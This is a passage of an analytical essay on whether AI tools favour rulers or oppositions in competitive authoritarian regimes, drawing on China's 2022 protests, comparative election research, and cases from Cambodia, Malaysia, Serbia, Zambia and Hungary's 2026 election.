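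The larger test came that November, when a fire in a locked-down apartment building in Urumqi killed at least ten people and protests spread to at least 39 cities within days. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as whiplash, in which years of rigid control produced an outburst that surveillance could not contain and that forced Beijing to retreat.

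Other accounts give the protests a smaller role. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, argues that the cost of lockdowns and the spread of the Omicron variant mattered more. The leadership had approved a first relaxation on 10 November, two weeks before the fire, and Pei thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Thornton (2023), in *The A4 Movement*, also denies that the protests were the main cause. Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a party newspaper, called the protests a major political factor in speeding up the change, according to the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*. All three views are compatible with the protests having hastened a decision the government was already approaching for other reasons.

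The protesters also objected mainly to lockdowns that closed whole districts, to constant testing and to the officials who enforced both, rather than to errors in classifying individuals. Thornton calls the rising discontent predictable and describes stories of hardship flooding social media for months. The leadership had this information but kept the policy. AI that reports public anger more accurately is of little help to a ruler who won't act on those reports.

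Surveillance worked better after the protests than before them, because a person whose phone was next to a demonstration at midnight is far more likely to be a protester than someone picked at random. The police used phone location data to find people who had been at the scene, and then used cameras, informants and the contacts of those already under arrest. Some protesters had prepared for this. A student in Shanghai described learning from Hong Kong's demonstrators to switch off devices before leaving home, pay in cash and wear a mask. Better information also makes it possible to target repression narrowly. In this case, the police concentrated on organizers and often let onlookers go with a stern threat, according to the Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*.

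China is a closed autocracy, so none of this shows what happens when the people the tools anger can vote. The Henan depositors had no opposition party to take up their case, whereas in a competitive authoritarian regime a rival candidate could have made the red codes a campaign issue. China also has better records and a stronger police force than most competitive authoritarian governments. With the same software, those governments would probably make more mistakes and have less force to use against the people they had wronged.

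## The case that the effect depends on the regime and on who uses AI

Some scholars think AI has no built-in tendency to help either rulers or their opponents. Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Molly Roberts of the University of California San Diego, who both study Chinese censorship, took this position when the political scientist Rory Truex asked them, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, how AI would change the balance between autocrats and citizens. They compare AI with social media, which many people expected to free the citizens of dictatorships. Social media did help citizens organize, but governments also used it for repression. Roberts thinks the result depended on when and how each side used social media and on which side used it better, and she expects the same of AI.

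Feldstein's 2019 work stressed what rulers gain from AI. In their introduction to the essay collection *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that AI has since spread to many more repressive governments, but add that it helps citizens organize and expose corruption. Carrozza and colleagues, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also think AI puts pressure on every kind of regime.

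### Timing, capacity and trust

Roberts describes surveillance as a game of cat and mouse. If she is right, each side's lead lasts only until the other adapts, so a ruler benefits most if an election falls while he is ahead. He may also lose his lead when he needs it most. Roberts cites Eddie Yang of Purdue University, who argues that censorship software trained on self-censored writing may fail in a crisis, when people suddenly write things that were not in its training data.

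Capacity means what a state can already do with its staff, money and records. Carrozza and colleagues point out that China took decades to build its surveillance system on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. Governments without such a network can now buy the main components of a surveillance system as a package, often as part of a "safe city" project. Feldstein and Joshi add that the cost of running advanced models is falling fast, so poorer states can afford them too. They also cite a measure of digital repression whose average across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, but this is weak evidence about AI because the practices they list include internet shutdowns, which don't require it.

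Carrozza and colleagues cite research that finds less protest where people trust the government more, and suggest that surveillance and censorship can reduce that trust. Truex's guests are less sure of this. Roberts notes that many people in China support face recognition because of crime. Pan expects little opposition as long as most people notice only that benefit and the harm falls on a small minority. She says the 2022 lockdowns provoked protest because they disrupted daily life for much of the population.

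The best evidence that AI does not simply favour rulers comes from China. According to the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, the number of protests there has kept rising while surveillance has spread. Carrozza and colleagues concede that surveillance cameras may still be suppressing some protests.

Feldstein and Joshi's examples of successful challengers are Hungary, where voters removed a powerful government in April 2026, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office. The two Asian cases are weak evidence about AI, since the protesters used smartphones and social media. Nepal's government had also come to power democratically, and it set off the mass protests by blocking 26 platforms in September 2025 (Khilji 2026, *Gen Z Protests Across Asia Offer a Delicate but Renewed Democratic Order*). Bangladesh is a better example of a competitive authoritarian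 regime, because Levitsky and Way listed it as one in 2019. Its prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in 2024 after a crackdown that killed up to 1,400 demonstrators failed to stop the protests. But the authorities banned her party from the next election, in February 2026, so her fall has not clearly led to democratization.

### Does AI multiply organizational power or replace it?

The conditional view has two versions, which make different predictions. In the amplifier version, AI multiplies the organizational power a regime already has. A government with a disciplined party, loyal police and good records becomes much harder to remove, while a weak one gains little. For example, a camera network that produces an alert every minute is almost useless to a police force that has no officers free to respond.

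The law professor Nathaniel Persily (2026), in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, comes close to stating the amplifier version when he writes that AI "amplifies the abilities of all good and bad actors". But he is not writing about organizational power, and he also expects AI to let a challenger who can't pay for advertisements or campaign staff compete with well-funded incumbents. If AI only multiplied what each side already had, that challenger would stay at least as far behind. Gomes's model, in which the outcome depends on how well a government extracts data, fits the amplifier version better.

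Carrozza and colleagues, by contrast, think AI offers semi-democratic and hybrid governments a "shortcut" to powers they could not have built for themselves, though it has not given consolidated autocracies total control. They judge that in countries becoming more autocratic, AI does more to enable rulers than to constrain them. Like Feldstein and Joshi's point about falling costs, this implies that AI makes up for some of the organizational power that weak regimes lack.

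Which regimes benefit most from AI may depend on whether it multiplies their existing capacity or adds the same amount to each. Suppose a strong regime can investigate 10,000 suspects a year and a weak one 500. If AI doubles what each can do, the strong regime gains 10,000 investigations a year and the weak one gains 500. If AI instead lets each regime investigate another 5,000 suspects, the strong one's capacity grows by half, while the weak one can investigate eleven times as many people as before.

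Pan and Roberts support neither account. Pan asks whether generative AI will make surveillance more efficient for governments that already have it and whether it will allow others to start, but she leaves both questions open. She also warns that a government relying on foreign models could lose access if Beijing or an American company cut it off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce that risk, and Pan notes that China's models are open-weight. A government that has downloaded one can keep it, though it still needs the supplier for better versions. Its opponents can download the same model and remove the political restrictions.

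AI systems can also outlast the ruler who bought them. Carrozza and colleagues warn that once a government has connected a face recognition network to national identity records, the network is hard to remove, even if that government falls. An opposition that won despite an unfair election would then inherit the network and could use it to gain an unfair advantage in the next election.

### Does AI empty the middle?

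In the polarizing version, AI makes both opposition victories and full authoritarianism more likely, so fewer regimes remain competitive authoritarian. Many competitive authoritarian rulers are strong enough to tilt elections but too weak to abolish them. Cheap campaign tools might help more oppositions win, or do very well without taking power. A ruler frightened by a near miss might ban the opposition, and AI surveillance might help enforce the ban.

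This claim about competitive authoritarian regimes is a conjecture that nobody appears to have defended in print. The nearest published argument is in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), which uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which a country stays free only while state and society are strong enough to check each other. Bullock and colleagues argue that AI matching highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks could give the state so much power to watch and control people that it becomes a "despotic Leviathan". Such AI could also spread to individuals and private groups who overwhelm the state's authority, leaving an "absent Leviathan". But the paper is about free societies, and an absent Leviathan is a state that can't keep order, which is very different from a government that loses an election.

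The conjecture also requires one side in each country to gain a decisive advantage. If rulers and oppositions keep adapting to each other, as Roberts expects, the balance that produces tilted elections could survive. A ruler who can win such elections more easily also has less reason to abolish them.

Polarization would reverse a long trend. In *The great convergence*, Cassani (2024) counted 156 regime changes between 1990 and 2023, 55% of which led to hybrid regimes, a broader category than competitive authoritarianism that includes flawed democracies. Hybrid regimes peaked in 2019 and made up slightly less than a third of all regimes by 2023. Cassani links the decline to the pandemic, when non-democratic governments became more repressive, and to military coups in Africa.

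Other counts do not show a fall in the number of regimes between democracy and closed autocracy. According to Re: Russia, the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counted 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed ones in 2025. Democracy Without Borders reported 56 and 35 for the year before. V-Dem's electoral autocracies include Russia, so the category is broader than competitive authoritarianism, and one year is too short a period to reveal much.

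### What each version rules out

The main objection to the conditional view is that it fits every outcome and so predicts nothing. If AI helps whoever uses it better, then whichever side wins, the ruler or the opposition, must have used it better. Pan and Roberts give good reasons to distrust confident forecasts, but nobody can test their position until someone says in advance which conditions favour which side.

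The amplifier version rules out large gains for weak rulers. If it is right, the difference in survival between governments with strong organizations and those with weak ones should grow as AI spreads. If rulers with small parties and unreliable police began to survive crises that used to bring down such rulers, the amplifier version would be wrong and the shortcut account would look right. A single defeat like the Hungarian government's in April 2026 can't settle the matter, because even a much safer ruler will sometimes lose.

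The polarizing version rules out more outcomes because it requires both opposition victories and closures to become more common where governments and oppositions use AI heavily than in similar countries where they do not.

| Opposition victories | Closures | What AI would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer | No more common | Prolonging both the ruler's time in office and tilted elections |
| Rarer | More common | Keeping rulers in office while ending tilted elections |
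| More common | No more common | Making rulers more fragile |
| More common | More common | Emptying the middle |

Even if AI made both turnovers and closures more common, competitive authoritarianism would persist if the winners kept the playing field tilted. Suppose that in a group of 100 competitive authoritarian regimes, 20 have a turnover in a given period, half of those democratize, and five other regimes become fully authoritarian, leaving 85 in the category. If AI raises turnovers to 30 and closures to ten, and half of the turnovers still lead to democratization, 75 remain. But if none of the 30 winners democratizes, 90 remain, more than without AI, even though rulers lose more often. Democracies that slide into the category would add to the total.

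### Where the three views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether surveillance can stop an opposition from organizing. Those who expect AI to strengthen rulers think police can stop a movement before it forms. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that a regime can miss fewer real opponents only by punishing more innocent people. Pan thinks some autocracies can accept that tradeoff, and argues that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives. Roberts adds that more accurate systems might cause less backlash and so strengthen surveillance. By this reasoning, a ruler is safe as long as his mistakes affect few people, but the number he can safely affect is smaller in a country where a few percent of voters can decide an election.

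Researchers also disagree about whether controlling content moves votes. Feldstein earlier called AI a game-changer for shaping what people read and hear. Roberts sees a good deal of evidence that AI writes persuasively, but says studies of messages tailored to individuals have not found large effects so far. Pan doubts that persuasion measured in experiments will carry over to a real campaign, where every party uses the same tools and voters have limited attention. Her argument is less reassuring for competitive authoritarian regimes, where the government may control most television stations and the opposition can barely reach some voters. Pan and Roberts both worry more about a future in which people get most of their information from a few AI models, because whoever controlled those models would have great influence.

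A third dispute is about whether machines can replace people who might refuse orders. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million inhabitants, or about one watcher for every 60 people. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI could do this work for a fraction of the cost. Roberts agrees that a government could then rely less on people whose interests differ from its own. But the Stasi's size did not save the East German government in 1989, and Lian objects that cheaper surveillance does not replace the people who make arrests. Amodei expects AI to eventually replace them as well. Carrozza and colleagues stress how much China's control still depends on local officials and police.

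Finally, they disagree about who gains more from cheap tools. Cevallos (2025), in *How Autocrats Weaponize AI*, argues that regimes have a significant advantage because activists often lack money and training. The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, mainly studied how dictators use AI until late January 2026, when it decided that it could do more by equipping activists with AI agents (*How AI Agents Are Empowering Human Rights Defenders*). Roberts suggests one reason such agents might matter more to an opposition than to a government. Where a state has crushed independent organizations, a few citizens could use AI to search millions of public documents for evidence of corruption, work that used to require an organization the state could shut down.

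## How oppositions have beaten tilted electoral systems

Oppositions won elections in Nicaragua in 1990, Zambia in 1991, Croatia in 2000 and Kenya in 2002, even though the governments had abused state power to tilt them. Political scientists have compared hundreds of elections under authoritarian governments to learn why some rulers lose and most do not. Their work gives a rough idea of how often rulers lost before AI tools became common, and of what a ruler must prevent to stay in office.

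### Ties to the West and organizational power

By the end of 2008, 15 of the 35 regimes that Levitsky and Way studied had democratized. In *Between Authoritarianism and Democracy*, a review of their book, Nicolas van de Walle (2012) counted 19 of the others as still competitive authoritarian and one, Russia, as closed. Levitsky and Way's own dates suggest that Belarus had also closed, because they have it leaving the competitive authoritarian category in 1999.

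Rulers lost power in 25 of the 35 countries, but only 15 of those countries democratized. In the other ten, the new leaders kept the unfair system. The ruler or a chosen successor stayed in power in the remaining ten of the 35.

Levitsky and Way explain these outcomes mainly by two factors. The first is how closely trade, travel, aid, diplomacy and personal contact tie a country to the United States and the European Union. Where these ties were close, as in eastern Europe and the Americas, news of a stolen election travelled quickly, Western governments were more likely to react, and more people stood to lose if their country became isolated. No authoritarian government in this group stayed in power through 2008, and nearly every change of government led to democracy, even in countries as poor as Guyana.

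Where ties to the West were thin, as in most of Africa and the former Soviet Union, rulers' survival depended on their organizational power. This was the case in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. When rulers without it fell, their successors seldom democratized. Some weak rulers survived because they had a patron outside the West or because they led a country, such as Russia, that was too important for Western governments to push hard.

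Organizational power is the part of this explanation that AI could most easily change, because ties to the West make repression riskier whatever tools a government uses. If Levitsky and Way are right, surveillance software would have done little to help the rulers of Croatia or Slovakia but might have helped those of Malawi more, because they lacked strong organizations.

Van de Walle has doubts about Levitsky and Way's explanation. They score each country low, medium or high on ties to the West, exposure to Western pressure and organizational power, which allows 27 combinations for only three outcomes. Richer countries also tend to have more ties to the West, so income may explain part of what they attribute to ties. Their list also leaves out countries such as Nigeria and Guatemala, which van de Walle thinks closely resembled those on it. An explanation this flexible fits past cases more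 easily than it predicts new ones, and Malaysia later became a counterexample. Its ruling coalition lost the 2018 election, although Levitsky and Way had rated the country's rulers high on organizational power and its ties to the West low.

### What uniting achieves

Opposition parties can decide whether to run together, though they have little influence over their country's trade links or the size of its police. Suppose 40% of voters support the ruler, 35% support one rival and 25% support another. If all three run in a single-round election, the ruler wins. If the weaker rival withdraws and all of that rival's voters switch to the other, the ruler loses by 20 points.

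Howard and Roessler (2006), in *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, combined a statistical comparison of many countries with a close study of Kenya to examine elections that brought in a government considerably less authoritarian than the last. In the working-paper version, they concluded that an opposition coalition explained these outcomes better than the structural and institutional factors that scholars usually cite. In Kenya in 2002, regional and ethnic parties joined in the National Rainbow Coalition and defeated a party that had ruled for decades.

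Wahman (2012), in *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election*, re-examined the claim that uniting helps oppositions win, using 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries between 1973 and 2004. Coalitions did win more often, but politicians were also more likely to form them when they had a realistic chance of victory. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 100 weak rulers lose 40% of the time and 100 strong ones lose 10% of the time, whether or not their opponents unite. If opponents unite against 60 of the weak rulers and ten of the strong, coalitions will win 25 of 70 elections (36%) and divided oppositions 25 of 130 (19%). Coalitions win almost twice as often in this example, even though uniting has no effect on the result.

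Wahman also found that the gain in democracy was short-lived and came almost entirely from elections the opposition won. Part of it came from the way experts score countries, since ratings tend to rise whenever a government changes hands. *Uniting Against Autocrats* (Wahman 2012) found no clear difference in how far newly elected and re-elected governments democratized. Fair rules help a party while it is out of office, but once it wins, the unfair rules start to work in its favour. Kenya's coalition broke up in 2005, and the next election brought serious irregularities and ethnic violence on a scale the country had not seen before.

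Coalitions probably still win some votes that separate parties would not. *When you come at the king* (Samet, 2024) reports a median vote share of 36% for coalitions and 13% for individual parties in the elections it covers, although selection must account for some of the gap. Partial coalitions may not help at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that oppositions defeated leaders who were eroding democracy in 50% of elections when they formed a full coalition, 13% when they formed a partial one and 23% when they formed none.

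Recent elections have made the case for broad fronts look weaker. In Turkey's May 2023 presidential election, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the candidate of a wide alliance, won 45% in the first round to Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's 49.5%, according to the Center for American Progress, and lost the runoff. A year later, his party ran alone and won landmark local elections. Șar and Ayan Musil (2026), in *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone*, compare this with Hungary, where a single party beat Viktor Orbán in April 2026 after a broad front had failed. They argue that voters in both countries gathered behind one credible party, and that this happened more by chance than by design.

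Kim, Bernhard and Hicken (2022), in *Electoral Volatility and Regime Survival in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, examined 111 such regimes between 1945 and 2018. Democratization was more likely when the ruling party lost seats while seats also shifted among established opposition parties. The arrival of new parties did not have the same effect. Serbia's student list, a newcomer that won in October 2026, is an exception.

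An opposition therefore needs most voters who want change to choose the same challenger, and a formal coalition is one way to unite them. These voters must also think the challenger can win and would govern better, which they may doubt if they know the opposition only from state television. A government could use AI to try to turn opposition parties against each other, or to attack the reputation of the one candidate they might all accept.

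### How often rulers lose

Samet studied 286 elections held between 1990 and 2022 under authoritarian leaders or parties that had ruled for at least ten years. Opposition coalitions ran in 58 of them. Only 28 of the 286 elections (9.8%) ended in a turnover, according to *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research from CDDRL, a Stanford University centre.

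A risk of about one in ten per election adds up over repeated elections. If a ruler loses each election with probability *p*, he wins *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and loses at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Samet's rate, half that rate and double that rate.

| Chance of losing each election | Loses within three elections | Within five | Within ten |
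|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (half the rate) | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| 9.8% (Samet's sample) | 27% | 40% | 64% |
| 19.6% (double the rate) | 48% | 66% | 89% |

If AI halved a ruler's risk of losing any given election, the chance of losing within five elections would drop from about 40% to 22%. Half of all rulers would have lost by their fourteenth election instead of their seventh. With elections every five years, that is more than six decades instead of about three.

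Bernhard, Edgell and Lindberg (2026), in *Institutionalising electoral uncertainty and authoritarian regime survival*, found that the risk changes over successive elections, although the formula treats it as constant. They followed 262 authoritarian regimes from 1946 to 2010 and compared those that held competitive elections with those that held none or only sham ones. A regime was most likely to democratize around its first two or three competitive elections, and the danger fell from about the third or fourth. They think each victory makes the ruler look more legitimate and harder to beat, so opponents settle for smaller concessions and insiders stay loyal.

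Another possible reason is that weak regimes lose early, which leaves only strong ones to be counted later. Bernhard and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and the pattern held. But few regimes survive many competitive elections, and the researchers acknowledge that a handful of very durable ones, such as Botswana, could be producing the result. If the pattern is real, Samet's rate is too low for a new ruler, because the sample leaves out each ruler's first ten years.

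Rulers also differ in their risk of losing. Suppose half of them face a 20% risk at every election and half face none. The average risk at the first election is still 10%, but only about a third of the group will have lost after five elections, because the safe rulers make up a growing share of those who remain. Samet's sample covers authoritarian governments in general, so it probably includes some elections that no opposition could have won. If so, the rate of defeat in competitive authoritarian regimes is higher than 9.8%. A low rate can also be a sign that a regime has become closed, since a ruler who has banned his main opponents will hardly ever lose.

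Finally, 28 is a small number, and any true risk between about 7% and 14% per election could plausibly have produced it. The chance of losing within five elections could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 52%.

This uncertainty makes it hard to settle the argument about AI by counting defeats. By the usual standards of statistical testing, a researcher would need more than 400 elections under rulers who use AI heavily, and as many under rulers who don't, to reliably tell a 5% risk of defeat from a 10% risk. The rulers Samet studied held about nine elections a year. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, which also covers democracies, reports that ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Smartphones and early face recognition spread in those years, so either these technologies made little difference or their effects on rulers and oppositions cancelled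 out. Protests and vote shares are therefore better measures than defeats for detecting an effect of AI.

### Near misses in Cambodia and Malaysia

An opposition that almost wins may end up worse off than one that does only fairly well. In elections that rulers survived, Samet found that a moderately strong opposition vote tended to go with some democratic improvement, but democracy declined sharply when the opposition came close to 50%. The losses lasted for years and grew. Samet's explanation is that a near miss frightens the ruler but leaves him in control of the police and courts. Near misses were linked less strongly to repression and fraud than to overall democratic decline, and CDDRL suggests that rulers also have other methods, such as cutting the number of seats the opposition can contest.

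Elections can start a sudden political opening or tightening because people learn from them. Pop-Eleches and Robertson, in *Information, Elections, and Political Change*, studied 788 elections between 1992 and 2008 and looked for years in which two separate ratings of a country's political system moved sharply the same way. No such shift followed 87% of the elections. In a year without an election, a country had a 0.9% chance of a sudden opening and a 2% chance of a sudden tightening. An election raised the chance of an opening by 2.2 percentage points and the chance of a tightening by 1.1, bringing both to about 3%.

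Their explanation is that officials, judges and voters may learn from a flawed but real contest that the ruler is much weaker, or much stronger, than they thought. People learn nothing from a sham election, and a free election in an open country mostly confirms what newspapers and polls have already reported. Both openings and tightenings were more common after flawed but real contests. They were also more common when a published poll had shown support for the opposition. With such a poll, the chance of an opening was 6.3%, against 2.7% with no poll, and the chance of a tightening was 3%, against 1.2%. Weak governments may be more likely to face such polls, so the figures don't prove that the polls caused the change.

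Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, was similarly surprised in July 2013. The strongest opposition party had won only 22% of the vote in 2008, and he felt safe enough to pardon its exiled leader, Sam Rainsy. But the two main opposition parties had merged in 2012. The ruling party claimed 49% of the vote to the merged party's 44%, according to *Reassessing Cambodia’s Patronage System(s) and the End of Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020). *Cambodia Between the End of History and the End Times* reports that the ruling party fell from 90 to 68 of the 123 seats.

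The opposition alleged fraud, refused to take its seats and called for street protests. The police used violence, but Hun Sen also made concessions, including a reform of the election commission. The opposition still lacked the ruling party's village organization, dominance of the media and power over village chiefs, election officials and judges, according to World Politics Review's *Cambodia’s Democratic Transition Has Collapsed, With Dangerous Consequences*. By 2015 Hun Sen had withdrawn Rainsy's pardon, and Hun Sen's bodyguards had beaten opposition lawmakers in public.

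Two further pieces of news seem to have persuaded the Cambodian government to suppress the opposition. The ruling party usually did better in local elections than in national ones, because villagers depended on local officials for gifts and services. *Introduction to Special Issue*, an article on Cambodian politics, describes how the opposition showed in the 2017 local elections that it could compete in the provinces too. An outside polling firm hired by the government also found that the opposition had become even more popular since 2013. The government then arrested or exiled the opposition's leaders and dissolved their party, and no serious rival ran in 2018.

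In May 2013, Malaysia's opposition alliance won about 51% of the vote but lost the election, because the electoral map gave the ruling coalition 133 of 222 seats. Prime Minister Najib Razak's government then put pressure on its opponents, and Anwar Ibrahim, the alliance's leader, went back to prison in 2015. But the opposition parties stayed legal, and in May 2018 they defeated the coalition, which had governed since independence in 1957.

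The Malaysian opposition was less united in 2018 than in 2013, because an Islamist party had left the alliance and ran separately. The ruling party had changed more. Investigators in several countries were looking into billions of dollars missing from a state investment fund, 1MDB, and the scandal implicated Prime Minister Najib Razak. Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister who had once jailed opposition leader Anwar Ibrahim, left the ruling party over the scandal and became the opposition's candidate for prime minister. He could reassure rural Malay voters and officials whom Anwar had never won over. The ruling coalition's vote share fell from about 47% to about a third, and the opposition won. The new government collapsed within two years, so this turnover brought at most a brief democratization.

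Several differences may explain why one near miss led to closure and the other to defeat. Najib still had a comfortable majority after 2013 and could hope that new constituency boundaries and a split opposition would keep him in power. Hun Sen's majority had shrunk, his opponents were gaining in the countryside he relied on, and he had firmer control of his own party than Najib did. With only two cases, nobody can be sure which of these differences mattered.

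The polling firm told Hun Sen more about public opinion than his own officials had, and he used what he learned to avoid a fair election. Rulers who get such warnings from AI might do the same, at least if they control the courts and don't fear the reaction abroad.

### Proving the count and winning over officials

An opposition that wins the vote sometimes still has to get its victory recognized. In Serbia in September 2000, Slobodan Milošević's opponents had united behind Vojislav Koštunica. According to Bernhard and colleagues, Milošević and his supporters on the election commission inflated his total so that Koštunica would fall short of a majority and face a second round.

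The opposition had prepared for this with a parallel count. Volunteers copy the result at each polling station, or at a random sample of them, and add up the figures themselves. If the commission later announces a different result, the copies will show the discrepancy. A parallel count is very good at detecting changes to the totals, but it can't detect ballots that officials put in the box beforehand, or voters who stayed away out of fear.

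Pop-Eleches and Robertson note that key members of Milošević's elite began to desert him only after the opposition presented its count. A police commander who doubts the official result takes a great risk if he acts alone. Once everyone has seen the same figures, he has reason to think other commanders also doubt the official result and the ruler may soon be gone. Strikes and peaceful protests followed, and Milošević resigned. In Ukraine in 2004, the ruling side's candidate also won the official count, but judges and security officials changed their minds after mass protests, and the result did not stand. In Iran in 2009, the rulers falsified the result and put down the protests.

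Violence before the vote can backfire on a ruler in a similar way. *Surviving Elections* finds that leaders who use violence during campaigns are more likely to win, often because opposition parties boycott the election. But the violence also makes mass protest afterwards more likely, which raises the chance that the leader has to resign, faces a coup or must hold a new election. Shooting at the protesters does not reduce that risk. AI surveillance might allow narrower repression, which could spare a ruler those protests. This is one of the more plausible ways for AI to prolong his time in office.

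In Zambia, opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema lost the 2016 election to President Edgar Lungu by less than three percentage points. The police arrested him for treason the following year, and he spent four months in jail. But the government did not ban his party, and in August 2021 he beat Lungu by 59% to 39%, in part by winning the capital and the mining towns that had backed Lungu before. The Journal of Democracy described the victory as halting a decade of democratic decline.

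The economy contributed a good deal to the opposition's victory. Zambia had defaulted on its foreign debt in November 2020, and prices were rising quickly. The margin was also too large for modest fraud to reverse, and a network of church groups ran a parallel count that matched the official one. The government restricted WhatsApp and other services from election day until a court ordered it to restore them. Lungu at first complained that the election had not been free and fair in three provinces, but then conceded.

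Zambia suggests that a ruler who nearly loses an election will close the regime only if he is able to. Lungu had much the same motive as Hun Sen, but he faced judges who would rule against him and had a weaker party than Hun Sen's. Samet's pattern is an average, so cases like this don't contradict it.

### What AI could change

No study shows that an opposition needs all the conditions that helped these winners. Cambodia's opposition was united and gaining support in the villages, but it still lost all its seats because it had no allies in the courts or the police. Malaysia's opposition was divided in 2018 but won with the help of a former prime minister.

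AI could affect some of the conditions much more than others. A government can use it directly against opposition unity or a candidate's reputation, because both depend on what people say to each other and believe. A debt crisis is harder to hide because people notice it when they shop, although better records could help a government direct its remaining money to the voters who matter most. Defection lies between the two, since software can monitor officers more closely but has not yet replaced them. The table shows how each side might use AI, though some of these uses may have little effect.

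| Condition | Where it helped the opposition | How a ruler might use AI against it | How an opposition might use AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | Kenya, 2002 | Monitor talks between parties; send fake messages to set them against each other | Analyse polls to agree on the strongest candidate |
| A credible challenger | Malaysia, 2018 | Fabricate recordings; flood social media with attacks | Produce speeches, adverts and policy plans cheaply |
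| Reach beyond the party's home ground | Zambia, 2021 | Track local organizers; filter what people see on their phones | Translate and adapt messages for local audiences |
| A count it can prove | Serbia, 2000 | Circulate forged result sheets to cast doubt on real ones | Read photographed result sheets and add them up within hours |
| Defection | Ukraine, 2004 | Watch officials' messages; automate part of their work | Get evidence of fraud to officials quickly |
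| Outside pressure | Croatia, 2000 | Mass-produce denials and false accounts for foreign audiences | Document and translate abuses for foreign governments |
| A poor economy | Zambia, 2021 | Direct benefits to wavering voters; delete complaints about prices | Search public accounts for waste and corruption |

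## Hungary in 2026: a ruling party that campaigned with AI and lost

On 12 April 2026, Hungarian voters ended sixteen years of rule by Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz. The winning party, Tisza, was led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz official who had entered opposition politics two years earlier. Fidesz had written the electoral rules, dominated the media and filled social media with AI-generated attacks on Magyar. Demény, Krekó and colleagues judged in *Synthetic Influence* (2026) that Hungary had seen more deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) from people in government than any other European Union country.

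Political Capital, Demény and Krekó's institute, later described Orbán's system as an informational autocracy in a study of the election. Such a regime relies more on persuading people that the ruler is competent and has no serious rival than on violence. If AI propaganda can keep a ruler in office, it should help a ruler like Orbán.

### Rules that favoured the largest party

Hungary's parliament has 199 seats. Voters fill 106 of them in districts where the candidate with the most votes wins, and parties share the other 93 according to votes for national lists. Fidesz had shaped both parts to its advantage.

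Fidesz's advantage in the districts came from their unequal size. Scheppele (2026) writes in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters and some city districts as many as 90,000. In a two-way race with full turnout, about 45,000 votes could win either three of the smallest rural seats or one of the largest city seats. Hungary has about 8.1 million registered voters, or roughly 76,000 per district, so a district of 30,000 would be an extreme case. Almost all village mayors were loyal to Fidesz, and Scheppele says they bought votes and threatened to withhold state benefits from people who might desert the party.

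The German Marshall Fund's *Magyar Beat Orbán at His Own Electoral Game* describes a bonus in the allocation of list seats called winner compensation. If a candidate beats the runner-up by 10,000 votes, officials add 10,000 votes to the national list of the winner's party. A party that wins many districts by wide margins therefore also gets more list seats.

Fidesz had support all over the country, while its opponents were divided among many parties and strong only in Budapest and a few other cities. The electoral rules rewarded whichever party was largest and most widely supported, so from 2014 on Fidesz won two thirds of the seats with about half the vote. Magyar spent most of two years in the countryside, sometimes holding rallies in six or eight villages a day. On election night his party led in 93 of the 106 districts, compared with the 88 Fidesz had won in 2022.

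In the final results, Tisza won 141 seats with 55.8% of the list votes cast inside Hungary, according to Political Capital. In a proportional system, that share would have earned about 111 seats. Fidesz won 36.3% and took 52 seats, about 20 fewer than its proportional share, and the radical-right Mi Hazánk took the other six.

Early reports give lower figures for Tisza. Scheppele counted 138 seats just after the vote, when officials were still adding ballots from Hungarians in neighbouring countries. She expected Tisza to lose a seat or two because these voters usually back Orbán, but its total rose. The German Marshall Fund's figure of 53% of the popular vote probably includes the ballots from abroad, which would pull Tisza's share below the 55.8% it won at home.

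### The AI videos and how they spread

Fidesz told voters that a Tisza government would take orders from Brussels and Kyiv, drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine, cut pensions and bring back conscription. The party used AI to turn these claims into short films. Fidesz politicians published some of them, but the most widely seen came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a group aligned with Fidesz. The view counts below come from Demény and colleagues, except those in the last row, which come from Political Capital's later study.

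| Date | What the video showed | Publisher | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A cartoon attack on Tisza's supposed domestic plans | NEM | 28 million |
| 28 October 2025 | Magyar appearing to announce pension cuts | Orbán's campaign chief | 0.5 million |
| 31 October 2025 | Magyar and an adviser breaking into a home to take a young man for the army | NEM | 10 million |
| 6 November 2025 | Ukraine's president watching users of Tisza's app in real time | NEM | 10 million |
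| December 2025 | A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing harmful gifts to a family | NEM | 17 million |
| February 2026 | A girl waiting for her father, whom soldiers capture and execute | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | 1.6 million |

NEM's videos spread further mainly because it paid to promote them. The number of plays is much higher than the number of people reached. The Santa Claus video had 17 million plays in a country of about 9.5 million people, while its paid versions reached at least 1.9 million different users, according to Meta's records.

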